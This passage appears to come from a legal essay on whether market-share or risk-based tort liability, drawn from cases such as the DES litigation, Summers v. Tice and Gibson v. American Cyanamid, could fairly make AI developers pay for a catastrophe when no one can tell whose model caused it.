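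The objection is stronger when a company can prove that it did not make the DES pills a particular daughter's mother took. Under New York's rule, the company is liable anyway. It may still owe money to other daughters, and making it pay this one may be a sensible way to collect that debt. But it is hard to describe the payment as repairing a wrong to this daughter when the company has proved it did not harm her.

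Making developers pay for harm they may not have caused is even harder to justify for an AI catastrophe. Suppose five careless developers are equally likely to have caused a $1 trillion loss, and each pays $200 billion. The developer whose model caused the loss pays a fifth of what it owes, while the other four pay $800 billion between them for a disaster they had no part in. There will probably be no later disaster that offsets these errors.

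| Harm, for a company with a 20% share | Separate events | Events it probably caused | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES injuries | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Cyberattacks with unidentified models | 400 | 80 | 10% |
| One catastrophe | 1 | 0 or 1 | 200% |

A large number of victims makes no difference if one event harms them all. Each DES daughter's mother got her pills separately, so the manufacturer responsible could differ from case to case. If one model disables the hospitals and banks that a million people use, its developer alone has harmed all of them.

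Shavell's calculation still works before the catastrophe, when each developer's expected payments equal the harm it can expect to cause, and deterrence depends on those expectations. But corrective justice concerns the wrong that took place, which four of the developers did not commit. Anyone who wants to make them pay needs a reason that does not rely on averaging.

Even Weinrib (2024) doesn't think causal uncertainty always defeats a victim's claim. *Causal Uncertainty* argues that corrective justice can resolve three kinds of uncertainty, each in its own way. A court may not know which defendant caused the injury, whether the innocent or the careless part of the defendant's activity caused it, or whether proper care would have stopped a danger that already existed. All three can arise with AI, when nobody knows whose model an attacker used, whether the skipped tests mattered, or whether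 better safeguards would have stopped a determined criminal. A solution to one may not suit the others.

### Treating the risk itself as the wrong

One reply is that all five developers wronged the victims by exposing them to danger. If they were equally careless, only luck determined whose model caused the disaster. Christopher Schroeder argued in 1990 that corrective justice itself supports liability for increasing a risk, whether or not harm follows. Jeremy Waldron compared ordinary liability to a lottery among careless people. He thought such a lottery could be fair, but no fairer than charging them all for the risk.

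The usual objection to treating exposure to risk as the wrong is that a risk harms nobody unless it leads to an injury. If a driver speeds past a school without hitting anyone, the police may fine him, but the children's parents have no claim for damages. Supporters of share-based liability also require an injury before developers have to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that exposure is the wrong.

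Geistfeld adds that courts don't treat exposure to risk as the wrong itself. If *Summers v. Tice* had compensated the injured hunter for exposure to risk, he could have sued one of the two shooters alone and collected half his loss. Courts instead require the victim in such a case to sue everyone who might have fired the shot. A DES daughter could also easily prove that each manufacturer had put her at risk. If that were enough, fewer courts would have rejected market-share liability as a radical change.

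The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave another reason to doubt that equal carelessness means equal liability. She imagined a version of the hunting case in which Tice clearly did the damage. *Causation and Liability*, a reply to her, reports that she thought Tice alone should pay, although the other hunter, Simonson, had also acted badly. Most people would probably agree, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the wrong was creating the risk, since Simonson created just as much risk as Tice.

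Her example suggests that assigning shares is only a substitute for finding out who caused the harm, though it doesn't settle who should pay when nobody can identify the shooter. If a log found three years after the catastrophe proved that developer A was the source, each of the other four would have a strong claim to recover its $200 billion from A. Courts dislike reopening old judgments, and A might have no money left by then. A statute could at least give the four a right to repayment and a deadline for claiming it.

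### Defendants who blame one another

In his own reply, Geistfeld still treats injury as the wrong and asks what excuses a defendant may use. Suppose there had been three careless hunters instead of two. Each could correctly say that there was a 67% chance that one of the other two had fired the shot. If a court accepted that argument from one, it would have to accept it from all three. The victim would then recover nothing, although he had proved that one of them shot him.

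Geistfeld proposes a principle to prevent this. The plaintiff must prove that each defendant may have wrongfully caused the harm, that at least one of them did, and that each would be liable if it had. No defendant can then avoid liability by pointing to the others' wrongdoing if the same argument would free them all. He finds this principle in older cases, such as those in which two fires reach a house together and courts do not let either fire-starter avoid liability by blaming the other. In *Eagle-Picher v. Balbos* (1992), Maryland's highest court similarly refused to excuse an asbestos supplier merely because other suppliers' fibres would probably have caused the same disease.

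He also argues that the three hunters contradict themselves, because their excuses together imply that nobody fired the shot. This isn't quite right, because three people who each hold one of the three tickets in a raffle can all say they will probably lose without believing that no ticket will win. The hunters' excuses contradict each other only if a court treats each "probably not" as "no".

His argument about fairness is better. The ordinary standard of proof gives equal weight to two mistakes: holding a defendant liable for harm he did not cause, and denying compensation to a victim who deserves it. When a victim has proved that one of the defendants injured him, denying him compensation is certain to be a mistake. Ripstein and Zipursky argue similarly that neither side has a right to procedures that favour it, only to procedures that are not unfair.

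This reply is the most useful after a single catastrophe, because *Summers* also concerned a single injury and did not rely on averaging. Ripstein and Zipursky's defence of market-share liability would not cover that case, since four of the five developers may never have injured anyone. But the comparison with the fires is imperfect, because both fires reached the house, whereas at most one of the five models was involved in the catastrophe. Geistfeld accepts that *Summers* required a further judgement, that people whose carelessness combines to create the uncertainty should share the responsibility for it.

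That judgement is easy to accept for two hunters who each had a 50% chance of being the cause, but harder to accept for a developer that has a 20% chance and stands to lose $200 billion. The principle does not depend on the size of the loss or the number of defendants, but both affect how unjust a mistake is, even under several liability.

### Destroying the evidence

Ariel Porat and Alex Stein argued in *Tort Liability Under Uncertainty* (2001) that a defendant can also wrong a victim by making her case impossible to prove, which they call evidential damage. Justice Rand had already used the idea in *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), a Canadian case about a hunting accident. He reasoned that a careless hunter who obscures the evidence of who fired has destroyed the victim's ability to prove her claim.

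The theory fits cases in which developers delete their logs. Suppose five developers are equally likely to have caused a $10 million loss. If none of them kept logs, the victim recovers nothing. If A alone had kept a complete log, there is a 20% chance that the log would have identified A as the source and the victim would have collected $10 million. A's missing log therefore cost the victim $2 million on average, which is also A's share under the proportional rule. On this theory, A owes that amount for the loss of the victim's evidence, a harm that A certainly caused.

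The theory works only if failing to keep a log is itself a wrong. A developer that releases open weights may have no way to record how strangers use them, and no general rule requires it to try. Similarly, DES manufacturers did not destroy anyone's prescription. Geistfeld points out that the theory also cannot explain California's version of market-share liability, because in *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court* (1999) the state's supreme court refused to let people sue a third party for intentionally destroying evidence they needed. A legislature could solve much of this by requiring logs, because a developer that then failed to keep them would have broken a duty it knew about.

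### The careful developer that pays for a reckless one

All of these replies assume that every defendant did something wrong. A strict rule based on sales would also charge a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose A, B and C have equal market shares. A has reduced its annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe to 0.02%, while B and C have left theirs at 0.2%. A catastrophe happens and nobody can identify the source. Under market-share liability, A would owe $333 billion. The chance that A was responsible is 0.02/0.42, or just under 5%, so A would owe $48 billion if liability were divided by risk.

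Geistfeld makes the same point about an old legal puzzle in which a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence is that company A owns 51% of the town's buses and company B owns the rest. If A trains its drivers better, the chance that one of its buses caused the accident may be lower than 51%. For example, if B's buses were three times as likely to hit someone, the chance would be only 26%.

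Weighting shares by risk reduces A's bill, but A can still object that it was neither careless nor shown to have caused the harm. Ordinary strict liability drops the need to prove carelessness, and *Summers* relaxes the need to prove causation. A strict share rule does both, which makes it much harder to defend as compensation for a wrong.

If only careless developers had to pay, victims could lose some or all of their compensation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A's model caused a $1 trillion loss and a 30% chance each for B's and C's. If only A was careful, B and C would owe $300 billion each and the victims would bear the other $400 billion. If the chances were instead 60% for A and 20% each for B and C, the victims would probably recover nothing, because they could no longer prove that someone's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, as Geistfeld's principle requires.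 A fund could cover these losses without treating A as a wrongdoer.

### "Somebody else would have built it"

A developer whose model caused the catastrophe might still plead that a rival would soon have released an equally dangerous one.

Legal scholars have long discussed a similar puzzle in which one person poisons a man's tea and another shoots him before he drinks it. The poison does not excuse the shooter, who caused the death, while the poisoner behaved as badly but did not cause it. A related problem arose in *Baker v. Willoughby* (1970), an English case in which a careless driver permanently injured a man's leg and a gunman later shot him in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. Geistfeld reports that courts generally make the first wrongdoer pay for the lasting disability, even though the second would have caused it anyway. Otherwise, the driver could blame the gunman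 for the disability after the shooting, the gunman could reply that the leg was already damaged, and the victim would bear the loss.

The developer's excuse is weaker than the driver's because the gunman actually fired, while the rival's release is only a prediction, which the developer has a strong incentive to make.

The argument that others will build dangerous models anyway has some moral force before the release. A careful company may reasonably decide that it would do more good by competing with those developers than by staying out. But this bears on whether the company should build the model, and it does not excuse the company from paying for the damage. Someone who takes a television from a shop during a riot has to give it back, even if the next looter would have taken it.

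When nobody knows whose model caused the harm, developer A might also object to paying a share of the damages or a tax by arguing, perhaps correctly, that its marginal risk is zero because attackers could have used developer B's model. As an argument about fairness, this fails for the same reason as the hunters' excuses. B could say the same about A, and neither would pay for a danger they both created.

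The plea is a more serious objection to the charge's usefulness. Charging A prevents little harm if its customers move to an equally dangerous developer that pays nothing, so the plea gets stronger as more of the industry escapes the charge.

### A public charge instead of a private debt

Some writers would stop describing share-based liability as the repair of a wrong. In an essay that the Manhattan Institute promoted, the law professor Peter Schuck observed that courts had turned from corrective justice between individuals to "advancing public control of large-scale activities", which he treated as an ideological revolution. David Rosenberg welcomed a similar change in 1984 and proposed a "public law" vision of tort for cases of mass exposure. He later argued that deterrence was the strongest, and perhaps the only, justification for claims based on risk.

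If that is the real justification, a legislature seems better placed than a court to impose the charge. It can set rates for the whole industry, hear from companies that are not in the lawsuit and decide whether the money should go to victims. Gifford (2006) argues in *The Death of Causation* that legislatures have been comparatively successful at deciding who receives compensation and who pays. A levy also doesn't accuse a developer of causing harm, so a developer that pays $1 billion a year for the risk it creates has no reason to protest that it harmed nobody.

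A flat public levy, however, would be just as unfair to a careful developer as market-share liability is. The larger weakness of leaving the matter to the legislature is delay. If it has done nothing when the first catastrophe happens, the victims bear the whole loss. Judges adopted market-share liability because the women suing had no other remedy.

### Due process in *Gibson*

American companies have also raised this objection on constitutional grounds. In 1997, Ernest Gibson's family moved into a Milwaukee house built in 1919, where lead paint poisoned him. He sued seven companies under the rule from *Thomas v. Mallett*. The federal trial judge ruled for the companies because he found that risk-contribution liability violated their right to due process. The Seventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid* (2014).

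Judge Randa had relied on *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). In that case, Congress had ordered a company to pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners, at an eventual cost of $50 million to $100 million. The company had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965, 27 years before the law passed. Five Supreme Court justices agreed that making it pay was unconstitutional. Four thought the law took the company's property without compensation, while Justice Kennedy rejected that theory and found a violation of due process. The Seventh Circuit concluded that the case had produced no general rule for lower courts to follow.

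It therefore applied two much more lenient tests. Economic legislation is valid unless it is arbitrary and irrational, and a retroactive law is valid if applying it to the past serves a rational purpose. Judges have even more freedom when they develop the common law, because a new ruling always applies to the parties in the case, whose conduct is already over. Such a ruling violates due process only if it is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the law before that conduct. The Supreme Court had set this test in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), where it upheld a murder conviction even though the victim had died 15 months after the stabbing and state law had previously required death within a year and a day.

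The Seventh Circuit held that *Thomas* passed the test because *Collins* had been Wisconsin law for twenty years when *Thomas* was decided. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because the test concerns the law before the companies' conduct, not before the ruling. DuPont stopped making the pigment in 1924, sixty years before *Collins*, and even the last of the defendants had stopped by the 1970s. None of them could have relied on or planned for *Collins*.

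When the paint companies complained that they might pay for harm they had not caused, the court replied with the same averaging argument that supporters make for DES. That argument assumes that every victim sues and that every manufacturer can pay. But two of the eight main producers had gone out of business or into bankruptcy, and a Wisconsin jury divides the whole loss among the companies it finds liable, so the remaining companies would probably pay more than their share overall. The averaging argument would not be available after a single AI catastrophe, so a developer would have a better constitutional case than the paint companies did, but it would still face a test that few companies can meet.

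*Gibson* also limited what the legislature could do. According to the Wisconsin Civil Justice Council, which supported the companies' side, Wisconsin's 2011 restrictions applied only to future lawsuits. In 2013 the legislature used a budget bill to extend them to pending ones. The Seventh Circuit held that Gibson had a vested right to his claim under the state constitution, and that the legislature could not take it away when doing so would probably leave him with nothing. Foley & Lardner reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court later split three to three on the same question.

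Bexis (2014), a blogger on drug and device law, summed up the judges' attitude as "we can do it but you can't". The complaint has some force, because judges had created a new liability for conduct that was decades old, while elected legislators could not remove it from cases still awaiting trial. The two halves of the decision rest on different constitutions, but that would matter little to a company that lost under both.

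*Gibson* suggests that a state court could adopt a share rule after a catastrophe and apply it to AI models released years earlier. Developers would find it harder than DuPont did to argue that such a ruling was unexpected, since *Sindell*, *Collins* and *Thomas* all came before their first frontier models. They would have a better argument in a state such as Illinois, whose supreme court has rejected market-share liability. Even a constitutional ruling could still be unfair, because a developer that learns of the rule after the catastrophe cannot go back and keep better logs, buy insurance or hold back a risky model.

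A prospective statute would avoid this problem. It could specify in advance how courts will calculate developers' shares and what records would clear them, and courts would probably uphold it if it had a rational purpose. A statute that charged developers for past releases would be riskier, because *Eastern Enterprises* still shows that courts can strike down a severe enough retroactive charge. In a state that follows Wisconsin's rule on vested rights, legislators who want to protect developers would have to cap liability before a catastrophe, because they might be unable to limit the victims' claims afterwards.
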